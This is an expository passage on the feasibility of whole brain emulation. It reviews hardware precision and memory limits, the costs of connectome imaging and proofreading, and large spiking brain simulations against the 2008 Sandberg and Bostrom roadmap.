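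Brains also do many things at once, so parallel machines suit emulation in principle. In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom noted a debate about whether consumer graphics chips already sold for around $0.20 per billion FLOPS, which would have made them over a thousand times cheaper than the ordinary computers in their commodity trend. They thought emulation might gain several powers of ten if modellers could adapt it to such chips.

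Their main worry was that the mass market might move away from what emulation needs, for instance by trading processing power for lower power use. Something like this has happened, though chips have instead traded away numerical precision to serve AI, whose neural networks work well with less precise numbers. Gholami, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *AI and Memory Wall*, credit the move from 32-bit to 16-bit arithmetic with a more than tenfold increase in what the hardware can compute.

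A brain model may need more precision than 8-bit numbers provide. If a program stores a neuron's voltage in 8 bits over a range of 100 millivolts, the smallest change it can record is about 0.4 millivolts. When the voltage is rising by 1 millivolt per millisecond and the program updates it ten thousand times a second, each update should add 0.1 millivolts, but rounding to the nearest step reduces that to zero. The simulated neuron would never reach its threshold. In this case, 16 bits would be precise enough. Programmers can also do most of a calculation at low precision and correct the result at high precision. TOP500 reports that El Capitan, an American supercomputer, solves a standard set of equations 9.6 times faster this way with the same final accuracy. The fair comparison for emulation is therefore probably somewhere between the 8-bit and 64-bit rows, but nobody can place it exactly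 until researchers know which model they need to run.

AI demand also draws hardware away from scientific computing. Companies owned about 80% of the computing power in Pilz and colleagues' data by 2025, up from less than 40% in 2019. Only 27 new machines entered the TOP500 in November 2026, the fewest since the list began in 1993, according to Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026). The top ten did not change. ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026) quotes the list's organisers, who attribute the low turnover to where the hardware is going rather than to slowing technology.

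### Memory fell behind

Sandberg and Bostrom expected $1 million to buy 8,000 terabytes of working memory, enough for the spiking model, by 2019. TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets* (2026) gives an average price of $1.90 per gigabit in the third quarter of 2026 for DRAM, the standard kind of working memory. Since 8,000 terabytes is 64 million gigabits,

64,000,000 × $1.90 ≈ $122 million.

Much of this is due to a recent shortage. Demand for memory from AI data centres exceeds what manufacturers can make, and TrendForce's *Memory Price Outlook for 1Q26 Sharply Upgraded* (2026) forecast that contract prices for ordinary DRAM would rise 90–95% in a single quarter. But the roadmap's forecast had already failed before the shortage. At the 20 to 30 cents per gigabit that buyers paid earlier, the same memory would have cost $13 million to $19 million, and at the 2018 peak for server memory, about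 $1 per gigabit, it would have cost $64 million. If the roadmap's trend had continued after 2019, the memory would cost about $35,000 today.

Lux shows how far processing speed has outgrown memory. Its theoretical peak is 20 times the FLOPS that the spiking model needs, if 8-bit arithmetic is precise enough. But its graphics chips have 1.1 petabytes of memory in total, about a seventh of what the model needs. A laboratory would have to buy seven such machines to get enough memory, and most of their processing capacity would go unused.

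Besides storing enough data, a computer has to get it to the processor. Gholami and colleagues found that over 20 years the peak FLOPS of server hardware grew about 60,000-fold, while the rate at which DRAM delivers data grew about 100-fold and the rate at which chips exchange data about 30-fold. The resulting bottleneck is called the memory wall, a name William Wulf and Sally McKee gave it in 1995. They gave the example of a processor that finds 80% of its data nearby and has to fetch the other 20% from DRAM. If each fetch takes more than five cycles, fetching takes longer than calculating, and a faster processor makes no difference.

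How much slow memory delays a program depends on the program's arithmetic intensity, the number of operations it performs for each byte it fetches. Gholami and colleagues compared two language models, BERT-Base and GPT-2, that are similar in size and do similar amounts of arithmetic. GPT-2 took much longer to run because it produces text one piece at a time and has to reread its stored numbers for each piece.

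The roadmap's spiking model stores 8 bytes for each synapse and performs about 10 operations on them at each step. That is little more than one operation per byte, a very low arithmetic intensity. With 10^15 synapses and a thousand steps a second, the machine has to move 8 × 10^18 bytes every second. A machine that updates every synapse at each step will spend most of its time waiting for data, but programs that skip idle synapses can avoid much of this traffic.

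TOP500 publishes a second benchmark, HPCG, which solves equations whose coefficients are mostly zero, so the machine fetches a lot of data and does little with each piece. LineShine reaches 0.022 × 10^18 FLOPS, 0.8% of its theoretical peak, and El Capitan reaches 0.6% of its own. Fugaku, an older Japanese machine, has a fifth of LineShine's Linpack speed but nearly three-quarters of its HPCG speed. HPCG is not a brain model, and a brain model might run faster or slower. At LineShine's HPCG speed, 10^18 usable FLOPS would take about 45 such machines, whereas one would be more than enough if it ran at its theoretical peak.

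Designers could build machines that better balance processor speed and memory. Gholami and colleagues suggest giving up some peak speed for better caches (small, fast stores close to the processor) and more DRAM. *Co-Fabric* (2026) proposes linking processors more directly to address the same problem. Either approach would help emulation, and because AI systems now run into the memory wall too, there is a commercial reason to fund the work.

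### More researchers for each doubling

The later dates depend on the decade time staying roughly constant, and the effort needed to maintain it has grown for half a century. Bloom, Jones and colleagues calculated in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2017) that doubling the density of transistors on a chip now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017) reports their estimate that research productivity falls by about 6.8% a year.

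In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2022) uses this to argue against forecasts of runaway growth in machine intelligence. He compares research to fishing in a pond, where people catch the easy fish first and each later one takes longer. He considers the growth in chip research unsustainable, and notes that many forecasters expected Moore's law to end within the decade and most of the rest thought it had already ended. He also argues that artificial researchers would face the same problem, because the easy discoveries have already been made.

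His argument also applies to the roadmap's later dates, though he wasn't writing about brain emulation. On the commodity trend, $1 million won't buy enough computing power for an emulation at the chemical level of detail until 2087. If research productivity keeps falling as it did between 1971 and 2014, keeping up that pace until then would take roughly 60 times as many researchers as today.

Bloom and colleagues themselves say, however, that exponential growth has continued because research effort has so far grown fast enough to make up for each researcher achieving less. *Must-Read*, a comment on their paper from Equitable Growth, also questions whether "harder" is the right word. After 25 doublings, chips are over 30 million times as dense as they were, so the next doubling adds vastly more transistors than the first one did and could be expected to take more people.

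This reply holds for the past, and the 49% annual gain since 2023 shows that the price of AI computing was still falling several years after many people expected it to stop. But further gains depend on someone continuing to pay for them, and for now AI companies do. Thorstad's argument gives good reason to distrust a date as distant as 2087, but only weak reason to distrust one as near as 2030.

### Energy

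A living brain runs on about 20 watts. El Capitan draws 29.7 megawatts, as much as 1.5 million brains, and LineShine draws 42.2 megawatts. Low precision also reduces the power needed. Colossus needed about 300 megawatts for 2 × 10^20 FLOPS at 16 bits, so 10^18 FLOPS would take about 1.5 megawatts, as much as 75,000 brains.

Pilz and colleagues found that computing per watt in the leading AI machines has grown by a factor of 1.34 each year, or tenfold about every eight years. At that rate, a machine with 10^18 FLOPS would need only 20 watts in the early 2060s. The roadmap's dates don't account for the running cost of power until then. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, 1.5 megawatts costs about $1 million a year, as much as the roadmap allowed for the whole computer.

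## What must be measured in a brain, and can imaging deliver it?

Even with an unlimited computer, an emulation needs data from one particular brain: the shape of every neuron, its connections, and the properties that determine how it responds to its inputs. Microscopes could already show the shapes and connections in enough detail in 2008. The obstacles since then have been the volume of tissue, the labour of correcting tracing errors, and the many properties that ordinary brain images do not show.

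### Resolution and data volume

Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap specifies a resolution of 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres. Software has to trace structures as thin as the finest axons and the necks of spines, the small knobs on a neuron's receiving branches where many synapses sit. It needs several pixels across such a structure to follow it, so the roadmap asks for about 5 nanometres in the two directions within each slice. The 50 nanometres in the third direction is the thickness of the slice.

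A voxel (a pixel with depth) of those dimensions fills 5 × 5 × 50 = 1,250 cubic nanometres. *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics* (2024) gives the volume of a mouse brain as about 500 cubic millimetres and that of a human brain as about 1.2 million, which is 2,400 times as much. A cubic millimetre contains 10^18 cubic nanometres, so the counts are

mouse: 500 × 10^18 / 1,250 = 4 × 10^17 voxels

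human: 1.2 × 10^6 × 10^18 / 1,250 ≈ 10^21 voxels.

At one byte per voxel, the mouse images take up 400,000 terabytes and the human images about a billion terabytes. Published figures are two or three times higher because they assume different voxel dimensions or more bytes per voxel. *The Mind of a Mouse* puts a mouse brain at roughly 1 million terabytes. Zanichelli and colleagues give the same figure for a mouse, and 2 to 2.8 billion terabytes for a human, with voxels 10 nanometres on each side.

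The roadmap's spiking model needs only about 8,000 terabytes of memory, so the images of a human brain take up over 100,000 times as much space as the model researchers want to extract from them. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggested extracting the wiring from each batch of slices as it comes in, then deleting the images.

### From tissue to wiring map

A connectome is a map of all the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses between them. To make one, technicians first fix the tissue soon after death, using chemicals that preserve its structure. They then soak it in osmium or another heavy metal, which makes cell membranes stand out under an electron microscope, and fill it with resin so that it is hard enough to cut. These steps work well on small samples, but a whole mouse brain is nearly a cubic centimetre, and *The Mind of a Mouse* lists staining that much tissue evenly as one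 of the hurdles.

A diamond knife cuts the hardened block into slices. One millimetre of tissue yields 20,000 slices at 50 nanometres each, and a lost or damaged slice can break every fibre that runs through it. Payne, Sheridan and colleagues (2025) write in *E11 Bio Releases PRISM Technology for Self-Correcting Neuron Tracing* that nobody has yet traced neurons through sliced tissue measuring even one millimetre in all three dimensions. A mouse brain contains about 500 cubes of that size. The electron microscopes of 2008 could not take slices wider than 1 or 2 millimetres, so technicians would have had to saw a large brain into blocks first. Sandberg and Bostrom thought the damage along those cuts might become the main source of missing data.

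Some machines avoid handling slices by imaging the face of the block, shaving off a layer, and imaging the new face. This is more reliable, but it destroys each layer, so a layer cannot be imaged again. The roadmap describes a Harvard machine that instead collects the slices on a long tape. Researchers can scan the whole tape at low resolution, find a neuron that interests them, and then image only the parts it passes through in more detail.

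A scanning electron microscope builds an image one pixel at a time. In 2008 it could image stained slices at about a million pixels a second, so one microscope would have needed more than 200 years to image 10 cubic millimetres, a fiftieth of a mouse brain. Sandberg and Bostrom hoped for microscopes with 1,000 beams working side by side. They calculated that 1,000 such microscopes could image a human brain in under four years, provided that only a tenth of the tissue needed the full resolution. Meanwhile, 1,000 cutting machines, each ten times faster than the existing one, would need three and a half years to slice the brain.

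Software then shifts and stretches each image until it lines up with its neighbours, and traces the neurons. Google's flood-filling networks, for instance, start at one pixel and work outwards to find the others that belong to the same cell. Tracing programs sometimes split one neuron into several pieces or merge pieces of different neurons into one. A single wrong merge can join two large cells and give each of them thousands of false connections.

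People correct these mistakes by proofreading, which means scrolling through the images and checking each doubtful join. According to Asimov Press, this takes 20 to 30 minutes for a fruit fly neuron and can take 40 hours or more for a mouse neuron, which is much larger and has more branches. This is still much faster than tracing by hand. Around 2001, a person needed one to two hours to trace the membranes in one cubic micrometre, and at that rate a mouse brain would have taken at least 250 million person-years.

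### What researchers have mapped

| Nervous system | Neurons | State of the map |
|---|---|---|
| Roundworm *C. elegans* | 302 | Complete (1986), with about ten more since |
| Fruit fly larva | 3,000 | Complete (2023) |
| Adult female fruit fly, brain | about 140,000 | Complete (2024) |
| Adult male fruit fly, brain and nerve cord | 166,700 | Complete (2026) |
| Larval zebrafish, brain | over 70,000 | Imaged and traced, proofreading under way |
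| Mouse visual cortex, 1 mm³ | about 120,000 | Traced by software, about 1,500 neurons thoroughly proofread |
| Human temporal cortex, 1 mm³ | about 16,000 cells | Traced by software, 104 neurons fully proofread |

The male fly map, published in September in *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, 2026), is the largest finished connectome by number of neurons. *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) counts 125 million synapses in it and attributes it to a ten-year partnership between Google and the Janelia research campus. Unlike the 2024 map of a female brain, the male map includes the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, so researchers can follow a signal from the eyes to the legs. A Harvard and Princeton team published a map of a fly's brain and nerve cord three months before the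 male map, according to Neuroscience News' *Complete Drosophila Nervous System Mapped*.

*First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system*, from MRC LMB, the Cambridge laboratory that helped lead the work, reports that the connectome took 44 years of human labour. That is about half an hour per neuron, which is typical of proofreading for flies.

Nobody is close to this with a mammal. The cubic millimetre of mouse cortex is 0.2% of a mouse brain, and the human sample is 0.00007% of a human brain. People have not thoroughly checked most of the tracing in either sample. An American programme, BRAIN CONNECTS, aims to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028 and to have the infrastructure for a complete map by 2033.

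### What a mouse map would cost

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the original worm connectome cost about $16,500 per neuron in 2025 dollars, from sample preparation to proofreading, and that recent zebrafish work costs about $100 per neuron. That is a tenfold fall about every 17 years, while the cost of computing on recent AI chips falls tenfold every 5.8 years. The connectome trend is crude because it rests on two points from two species, and mammal neurons cost more. Asimov Press puts proofreading alone at about $1,000 per rodent neuron. A budget of $1 billion allows about $10 for each of a mouse's 70 million neurons, or about one cent for each human neuron.

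Wellcome, a British charity that funds medical research, published the standard estimate for mapping a whole mouse brain in 2023. According to Asimov Press, Wellcome estimated that imaging would cost $200 million to $300 million, with 20 electron microscopes running continuously for about five years. Human proofreading would add $7 billion to $21 billion, and the whole project could take 17 years. These figures assume electron microscopy and the tracing software of the time.

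Wellcome's *Scaling connectomics* estimates that proofreading 70 million neurons would take about 100,000 person-years, or about three hours per neuron. A mouse neuron can now take 40 hours, so the estimate seems to assume either better software or a lighter check. It was optimistic for the methods that existed, though it may look pessimistic beside the newer claims. At the current $1,000 per neuron, proofreading would cost $70 billion.

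### Expansion, barcodes and PATHFINDER

Light microscopes are much cheaper than electron microscopes, but they cannot separate objects closer than about 200 nanometres, four times the width of the thinnest axon. Expansion microscopy gets round this by embedding the tissue in a gel, similar to the absorbent material in nappies, that swells and enlarges the tissue with it. The nonprofit E11 Bio enlarged slices of mouse hippocampus fivefold, which gave an effective resolution of about 35 by 35 by 80 nanometres. Payne (2024), in *A roadmap to scale connectomics to entire mammalian brains*, expects light microscopes to match the resolution and speed of electron microscopes at a tenth of the cost. Expansion could therefore reduce the cost of imaging, which was the smaller part of Wellcome's total.

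E11 Bio's protein barcodes are meant to reduce proofreading. Researchers inject a mouse's brain with a mixture of viruses, each carrying the gene for one of 18 harmless marker proteins. Each neuron takes up a random few of the viruses and fills with the matching proteins. Antibodies then stain the proteins in several rounds, and the microscope records which ones each cell contains. Eighteen proteins, each present or absent, allow 2^18 − 1 = 262,143 combinations of at least one protein. Two touching fibres that look identical in a grey image will usually have different barcodes, so the software is less likely to merge them. If a slice is missing, the software can match barcodes across the gap.

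In the pilot by Payne and colleagues, barcodes let the software trace a neuron about eight times as far before making an error as it could in a single-colour image of the same tissue. They did not compare this with the best electron microscopy, and the result covers only neurons that had taken up the viruses. About 80% of the cells had a unique barcode. The sample was a hundredth of a cubic millimetre, and a mouse brain is 50,000 times as large.

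Neurons must be alive to make the marker proteins, so barcodes cannot help emulate a human brain that is already preserved. A person who wanted a barcoded scan would need virus injections throughout the brain before death.

Google's PATHFINDER is designed to reduce human proofreading without changing the tissue. It works on ordinary electron microscope images and proposes ways to join the fragments left by tracing. A neural network trained on thousands of verified neurons then scores each result on whether it has the branching and proportions of a real cell. Asimov Press reports that this cuts human proofreading time about 80-fold, to an hour for every 67,200 cubic micrometres. At that rate, proofreading a mouse brain would take about 3,700 person-years, and a human brain about 9 million.

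Dividing Wellcome's proofreading estimate by 80 gives $90 million to $260 million, about as much as the imaging would cost. This assumes that the 80-fold gain measured in mouse cortex holds in the rest of the brain. Further gains seem likely. Januszewski and Jain report that adding synthetic neurons to PATHFINDER's training data has made it faster and more accurate. *Autoproof* (2025) describes a model that, when tested on the male fly data, found 90% of the needed merges with 20% of the human effort. In *ConnectomeBench2* (2026), Brown, Farkas and colleagues released more than 716,000 expert proofreading decisions from four species for training such systems. They still call proofreading the step that limits the field's speed.

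The best-known low estimate comes from E11 Bio itself. Asimov Press' *Barcoding Brains* reports that it expects to deliver a mouse connectome in five years for $100 million. According to Payne's roadmap, this requires barcodes to remove nearly all the human proofreading, which he puts at more than 95% of the present cost. Imaging also has to become ten times cheaper, and automated tracing 10 to 100 times cheaper. Barcode variety and sample size each have to grow about tenfold every year.

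Zanichelli and colleagues consider the method unproven at scale. Max Schons, who worked on that report, accepts in his Asimov Press essay that there is now a path to a $100 million mouse map. But later in the essay he estimates that the first one would cost in the low hundreds of millions, even with proofreading almost fully automated. The $100 million figure is best treated as a development target that depends on achieving several large gains together.

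Schons multiplies the mouse figure by 1,000 to estimate that the first map of a human brain would cost about $100 billion. Scaling Wellcome's estimate for electron microscopy by volume gives a much higher figure, $480 billion to $720 billion for imaging alone, excluding proofreading.

### What a wiring map leaves out

A finished connectome shows which neurons connect, where, and through how many synapses. To run a model, a programmer also has to enter how strongly each synapse acts, how quickly it weakens with repeated use, and what makes each neuron fire. Sandberg and Bostrom described estimating these values from images as the hardest and least understood part of the problem.

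Electron microscope images contain some clues to a synapse's effect and strength. Synapses with a thick band of protein on the receiving side mostly excite the next neuron, while those with a thin band seem to inhibit it. Large synapses tend to be stronger. But some synapses are silent because they lack the AMPA receptors that normally respond to the transmitter. These look the same as working synapses, so a model built from images alone would give them a strength they do not have. Electrical synapses are also easy to miss in images with pixels 5 nanometres wide, because their two membranes are only 2 nanometres apart.

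Ion channels, the pores that let charged particles through a neuron's membrane, cause a subtler difficulty. Modellers have found that quite different mixtures of channels can produce the same firing pattern, but the mixtures that work form narrow, separate groups. A modeller who guesses each value or takes an average will probably end up between groups, with a neuron that fires wrongly.

Neuromodulators such as dopamine change how whole populations of neurons respond, but a wiring map reveals little about where these chemicals go or which cells have receptors for them. The map also lacks the rules by which synapses change, since a scan records each synapse at only one moment. An emulation with the right synaptic strengths but the wrong learning rules might start out with the original's memories, then fail to form new ones or slowly corrupt the old ones.

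Expanded tissue can supply part of what is missing, because technicians can wash it with labels for particular proteins. In its pilot, E11 Bio stained five synaptic proteins besides the barcodes, and used them to locate about 9 million synapses and distinguish excitatory from inhibitory ones. Current methods can label roughly 20 proteins in the same sample. Nobody knows how many a model needs, and Schons warns that it might be hundreds.

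### Recording living brains

The other way to find these values is to record neurons' activity and adjust the model until it reproduces that activity. Modellers also need separate recordings to test the fitted model. No one has yet recorded more than 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain at once with single-cell detail.

Electrodes can time spikes to the millisecond, but they sample only hundreds to a few thousand neurons, and inserting them damages tissue. Calcium imaging records far more neurons. Researchers engineer neurons to make a protein that glows when the cell is active, then film them through a microscope. This method has recorded about a million neurons in mouse cortex and about 80% of the brain in larval zebrafish, which are transparent. It usually captures only 1 to 30 frames a second, too few to separate individual spikes in many types of neuron. Voltage imaging, a newer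 method, is fast enough to show single spikes and has recorded tens of thousands of neurons, but only for short periods.

Even a small brain can be hard to record. The worm C. elegans has 302 neurons, yet the best recordings cover about half of them, and less than a third if the worm can crawl freely. A crawling worm's head swings by nearly twice its own width every second, and its body twists into shapes that tracking software cannot follow. Critics of brain emulation often point out that nobody has emulated the worm, although researchers have had its wiring since 1986. Schons replies that the shortage of recordings is part of the reason.

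Mammalian brain tissue scatters light, so microscopes can see single cells only in the top 1 to 1.5 millimetres. Sampling every neuron 200 times a second would require 14 billion measurements a second in a mouse and 17 trillion in a human. Filming a million neurons 20 times a second gives 20 million measurements a second, which is 700 times too few for the mouse and 860,000 times too few for the human. Zanichelli and colleagues do not expect any foreseeable technology to record a whole mouse brain this way.

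Observing neural activity would not be enough in any case. If two neurons are always active together, one may be driving the other, or a third may be driving both. To find out which, experimenters have to switch neurons on or off, for example with light, and see what changes.

Zanichelli and colleagues propose to work around the recording limit by studying small animals first. By mapping a zebrafish brain, recording its activity and labelling its molecules, researchers may learn rules that predict how a neuron behaves from its structure and chemistry. They could then apply those rules to mammal brains, which they can map after death but cannot fully record. A group from Harvard, Janelia and Google has recorded about 70,000 neurons in one zebrafish larva and then imaged the same brain under an electron microscope. A preliminary version of a combined dataset is now public. The work has cost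 more than $10 million since 2019. Schons calls this way of inferring activity speculative and surprisingly underexplored, but there is no obvious alternative for a human brain.

He also expects the first emulations to be generic brains without any particular person's memories and personality, because data are scarce and modellers will have to combine measurements from many individuals. Such a model would fail the roadmap's test of individual brain emulation, however well it ran.

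### The Warwick review

In 2026, Ruohan Zhang and colleagues published a review of digital twin brains, which are models of one living person's brain that researchers keep updating with new measurements. The University of Warwick's *How close are we to building a digital copy* summarises the review's argument. How faithful such a model can be depends on the resolution of the measurements, how much of the brain they cover, and how often researchers can repeat them. A larger computer allows the model to include more neurons, but it doesn't supply the data on what those neurons should be like. The review proposes ranking models by the measurements behind them rather than by their number of neurons.

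Because nobody can measure a whole human brain at the level of synapses, Zhang and colleagues suggest combining several sources. Electron microscopy would show the exact wiring of a few small regions, statistical maps would fill in typical cells and circuits elsewhere, and MRI scans would tailor the result to one person.

The argument only partly applies to the roadmap's kind of emulation. The Brighter Side of News' *Creating a digital copy of the human brain faces a bigger problem* notes that electron microscopy generally requires fixed tissue, so it cannot follow a living brain as it changes. That prevents it from providing the repeated measurements a twin needs, but an emulation made from a preserved brain needs only one good scan. Resolution and coverage matter as much for an emulation as for a twin. The review's practical method would fall short of emulation in the 2008 sense because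 it fills in most of the connections from statistics.

### Which steps follow computing trends

Storage and tracing benefit most directly from cheaper computing. Payne estimates that keeping the raw images of one mouse brain in the cloud would cost more than $1 billion. At the same price per byte, storing the images of a human brain would cost about $2.4 trillion. Cheaper storage would lower both figures, and so would better software. One compression method that Zanichelli and colleagues cite shrinks the images up to 128-fold, which would at best reduce the cost for a human brain to about $19 billion. Alignment and tracing can be run on separate blocks of images, so a laboratory can speed them up by buying more processors.

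Proofreading used to depend on how many people a project could train and pay. With PATHFINDER and similar systems, computers can do much of this work, the clearest case of progress in AI removing a large part of the cost of scanning. The remaining errors are the ones the software can't correct, so more processors alone may not fix them, and they can't restore a missing slice.

Microscopes have improved for other reasons. Wellcome's plan implies that each one records about 160 million bytes a second, roughly 160 times the 2008 rate for stained slices if each pixel takes one byte. Computing contributed indirectly, because chipmakers wanted machines with many electron beams for drawing circuits, and Sandberg and Bostrom had expected microscope builders to borrow the technology. They thought microscopes could reach a billion pixels a second within ten years, about six times the rate in Wellcome's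 plan. A project would need 48,000 of the plan's microscopes to image a human brain in five years.

Chemistry and mechanics determine how long it takes to fix, stain, expand and cut tissue. Faster chips do not make osmium spread evenly through a brain or stop a slice from tearing, although better control software may help a little. Light scattering and the damage electrodes do to tissue also limit live recording. Schons expects AI to speed up some steps enormously, but doubts that the gains will multiply across dozens of steps that must succeed one after another. His optimistic date for a human emulation is the late 2040s, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars, but he says it could take 20 to 50 years longer.

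In Sandberg's 2014 model, scanning took about ten years and was the last requirement to be met in only 8% of scenarios. Wellcome allowed up to 17 years for a mouse brain, which has less than a thousandth of the volume of a human brain. The 8% figure is probably too low unless automation speeds up slicing and imaging as it has begun to speed up proofreading.

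## What have the largest and smallest brain models shown?

A shortage of computing is not the only obstacle to brain emulation. If it were, researchers should have emulated the smallest brains long ago, since an ordinary computer can run models of them, and human-sized brains should follow as supercomputers grow. Researchers have had a wiring map of a worm since 1986, and in 2005 a researcher ran a network with as many neurons as a human brain. The large models had plenty of computing but almost no data about any particular brain, while the small ones had all the computing they needed and at least part of the data.

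### The cost of a run

Most large models use simple spiking neurons and advance time in small fixed steps. At each step the computer updates the voltage of every neuron. When a neuron fires, the computer also has to deliver the spike through each of that neuron's synapses. One second of brain activity therefore costs about

c_U × N / dt + c_P × F × N × p

operations. Here N is the number of neurons, dt is the time step in seconds, F is the average number of spikes per neuron per second, and p is the number of synapses through which each neuron sends its spikes. Updating a neuron once takes c_U operations, and delivering one spike through one synapse takes c_P.

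For a human brain, take 86 billion neurons with 10,000 synapses each, firing once a second, and a time step of a tenth of a millisecond:

neuron updates: 8.6 × 10^10 / 10^-4 = 8.6 × 10^14

spike deliveries: 1 × 8.6 × 10^10 × 10^4 = 8.6 × 10^14.

If each update and each delivery takes ten operations, a computer needs about 1.7 × 10^16 FLOPS to keep pace with a living brain. The 2008 roadmap's figure for a spiking model is 10^18 FLOPS, about 60 times as much, mainly because its model updates every synapse at every step, whether or not a spike has arrived. If neurons fire seven times a second instead of once, the number of deliveries grows sevenfold and the total about fourfold.

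LineShine, the fastest machine on the TOP500 list, is about 130 times as fast as the formula requires at one spike a second. But the formula counts only arithmetic, and large brain models spend much of their running time on other work.

Delivering a spike takes little arithmetic, but the computer first has to fetch the list of targets from memory, and the targets are scattered throughout memory. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model the size of a human brain that ran on most of LineShine. The simulation sustained 2.4 × 10^16 FLOPS, about 1% of the theoretical peak of the processors it used.

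A simulation also needs enough memory to store its synapses. According to DV Hardware, a simulation on Japan's K computer used about 1,000 terabytes for 10.4 trillion synapses, or nearly 100 bytes per synapse. The roadmap allowed only 8 bytes. At 100 bytes each, 10^15 synapses would fill 100,000 terabytes.

Communication between processors adds to the load. No single processor can hold a human-sized model, so programmers spread it over thousands, and a typical neuron sends spikes to neurons on many of them. In Feng and colleagues' model, each of about 295,000 running processes sent spikes to 19,000 others on average, in messages averaging 357 bytes. Network links approach full speed only with packets of about 4,000 to 8,000 bytes, so messages this small would use about 4% of a link's capacity. The work is also uneven because some brain regions fire more than others, and in many simulators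 all the processors wait at each step for the slowest one.

### Networks the size of a human brain

Eugene Izhikevich finished the first simulation of a human-sized brain model in October 2005. According to his account, reproduced in *Simulation of Large-Scale Brain Models*, the network had 100 billion neurons and almost 10^15 synapses. Simulating one second of activity took 50 days on a cluster of 27 processors, 4.3 million times slower than real time. The network produced alpha and gamma rhythms, which also appear in recordings of real brains, and groups of neurons moved between active and quiet states.

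Many different networks share these properties. *Large brain simulations* describes the model as a simplified version of a smaller one, with the same anatomy but without plasticity, the changes in synaptic strength that underlie learning. Izhikevich ended his account by asking, "Why did I do that?"

IBM simulated a larger network. KurzweilAI's *human-scale neural network simulation* reports a 2012 run with 530 billion neurons, six times as many as a human brain, that ran 1,542 times slower than real time. IBM's researchers wrote that they had not built a biologically realistic simulation of the brain. An earlier IBM paper, Ananthanarayanan (2009), did include synapses that learn, in a network of 1.6 billion neurons that exceeded the scale of a cat's cortex. Programmers can therefore put learning into a large network, but they have to guess the rules.

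A group at Fudan University in Shanghai did the most to base a large model on one person's brain. For *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain*, Lu, Du and colleagues (2022) scanned the paper's corresponding author with several kinds of MRI and built a network of 86 billion spiking neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses on 14,012 graphics chips. Simulating one second of activity took 65 seconds when the neurons fired about seven times a second, and 119 seconds when they fired 30 times a second. The often-quoted speed of 1/120 of real time therefore applies to the higher firing rate.

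Those timings fit the formula for the computation required fairly well. A straight line through them suggests that the model would need nearly 50 seconds of computing per simulated second even if no neuron fired. That time goes to updating every neuron and synchronizing the 14,012 chips, so lower firing rates would not reduce it.

MRI cannot show individual synapses, and the type of scan Lu and colleagues used does not show which way a bundle of fibres carries signals. They used the scans to estimate how strongly about 24,000 small blocks of tissue, each containing several million neurons on average, connect with one another. Their software then drew individual connections at random to match those estimates. They gave each cortical neuron 1,000 inputs, though the true number may be as high as 10,000, and left out signal delays and learning.

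They then adjusted the synapse strengths until the model reproduced the subject's brain activity as measured by functional MRI (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen. At rest, the model's signals and the real ones had an average correlation of 0.93. This measures fit rather than predictive accuracy, because the same signals were used to set the synapse strengths.

A second experiment was a harder test. The subject looked at pictures and rated how pleasant they were. The researchers adjusted the input to the model's main visual region until activity there matched the scans, and let the signals spread. The average correlation between the model's activity and the scans was 0.53 over the whole brain, with 0.79 in the cerebellum but only 0.35 in the brainstem. The researchers could predict the subject's ratings from the model's activity with a correlation of 0.575 over 30 trials. This is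 better than chance, but the model's input came from the subject's own brain scans during those trials, not from the pictures.

The way they fitted the model limits what these numbers can show about emulation. They fitted it on a network of 200 million neurons with 100 synapses each, then built the full network by drawing its values from the same distributions. The full network gave much the same fMRI signals as the smaller one, which had 1/430 of the neurons, so matching those signals cannot show whether the individual neurons and synapses are right.

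(They also checked the computing itself. A small test network inside the large one fired at the same times as an identical copy on ordinary processors, so the program solved its equations correctly. That is worth knowing, but it says nothing about whether they were the right equations.)

Feng and colleagues doubled the number of synapses in 2026. Their model also has 86 billion neurons, with 100 trillion synapses inferred from MRI, and it ran on 11.2 million of LineShine's cores. They report how well the program scales but no slowdown factor. They show the spikes of 5,638 neurons in a normal and an epileptic version, and describe the epileptic activity as more irregular and clustered. They left out learning because there was too little evidence to set its parameters across a whole brain. They acknowledge that the output of spiking simulations does not yet match fMRI signals, and call the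 shortage of detailed recordings a key challenge.

### Jülich, JUPITER and the mouse cortex

In 2025, Tangermann reported that a team led from the Jülich Research Centre in Germany had shown that a network as large as the human cortex, with 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections, could run on JUPITER, a new European supercomputer. In the paper behind the news, a network of that size is a projection. Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs*, ran 230 million neurons and 2.59 trillion synapses on 1,024 graphics chips of an Italian machine, Leonardo. For larger sizes, they had four processes each build their share of a huge network as if the rest of it existed. These trials show how much memory the full network would take and how long it would take to set up, but no neuron fires in them.

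The 230-million-neuron network had random wiring. Golosio and colleagues also ran a more realistic model of 32 visual areas in a macaque's cortex, with 4.1 million neurons and 24 billion synapses, about 15 times slower than real time. They checked it by comparing its firing statistics with those from an earlier version of their own software, which again tests the program and not the brain model.

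Markus Diesmann, who leads the Jülich group, told New Scientist that large networks can do qualitatively different things from small ones. That is a good scientific reason to build them, and it doesn't require copying any one person's wiring. Thomas Nowotny said of this project that simulations the size of a brain are not simulations of the brain, and his remark applies to every model described so far.

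The largest simulation with detailed neurons covers the whole mouse cortex, with about nine million neurons and 26 billion synapses. Researchers from Japan and the Allen Institute in Seattle ran it on the supercomputer Fugaku in 2025. GeekWire (2025) reports that the model divides each neuron into hundreds of compartments and ran 32 times slower than real time. The project's page, Neulite, calls its neuron type "perisomatic", meaning that the active ion channels sit around the cell body and the branches only conduct passively. The roadmap's level 5 could therefore require a more detailed model than this one.

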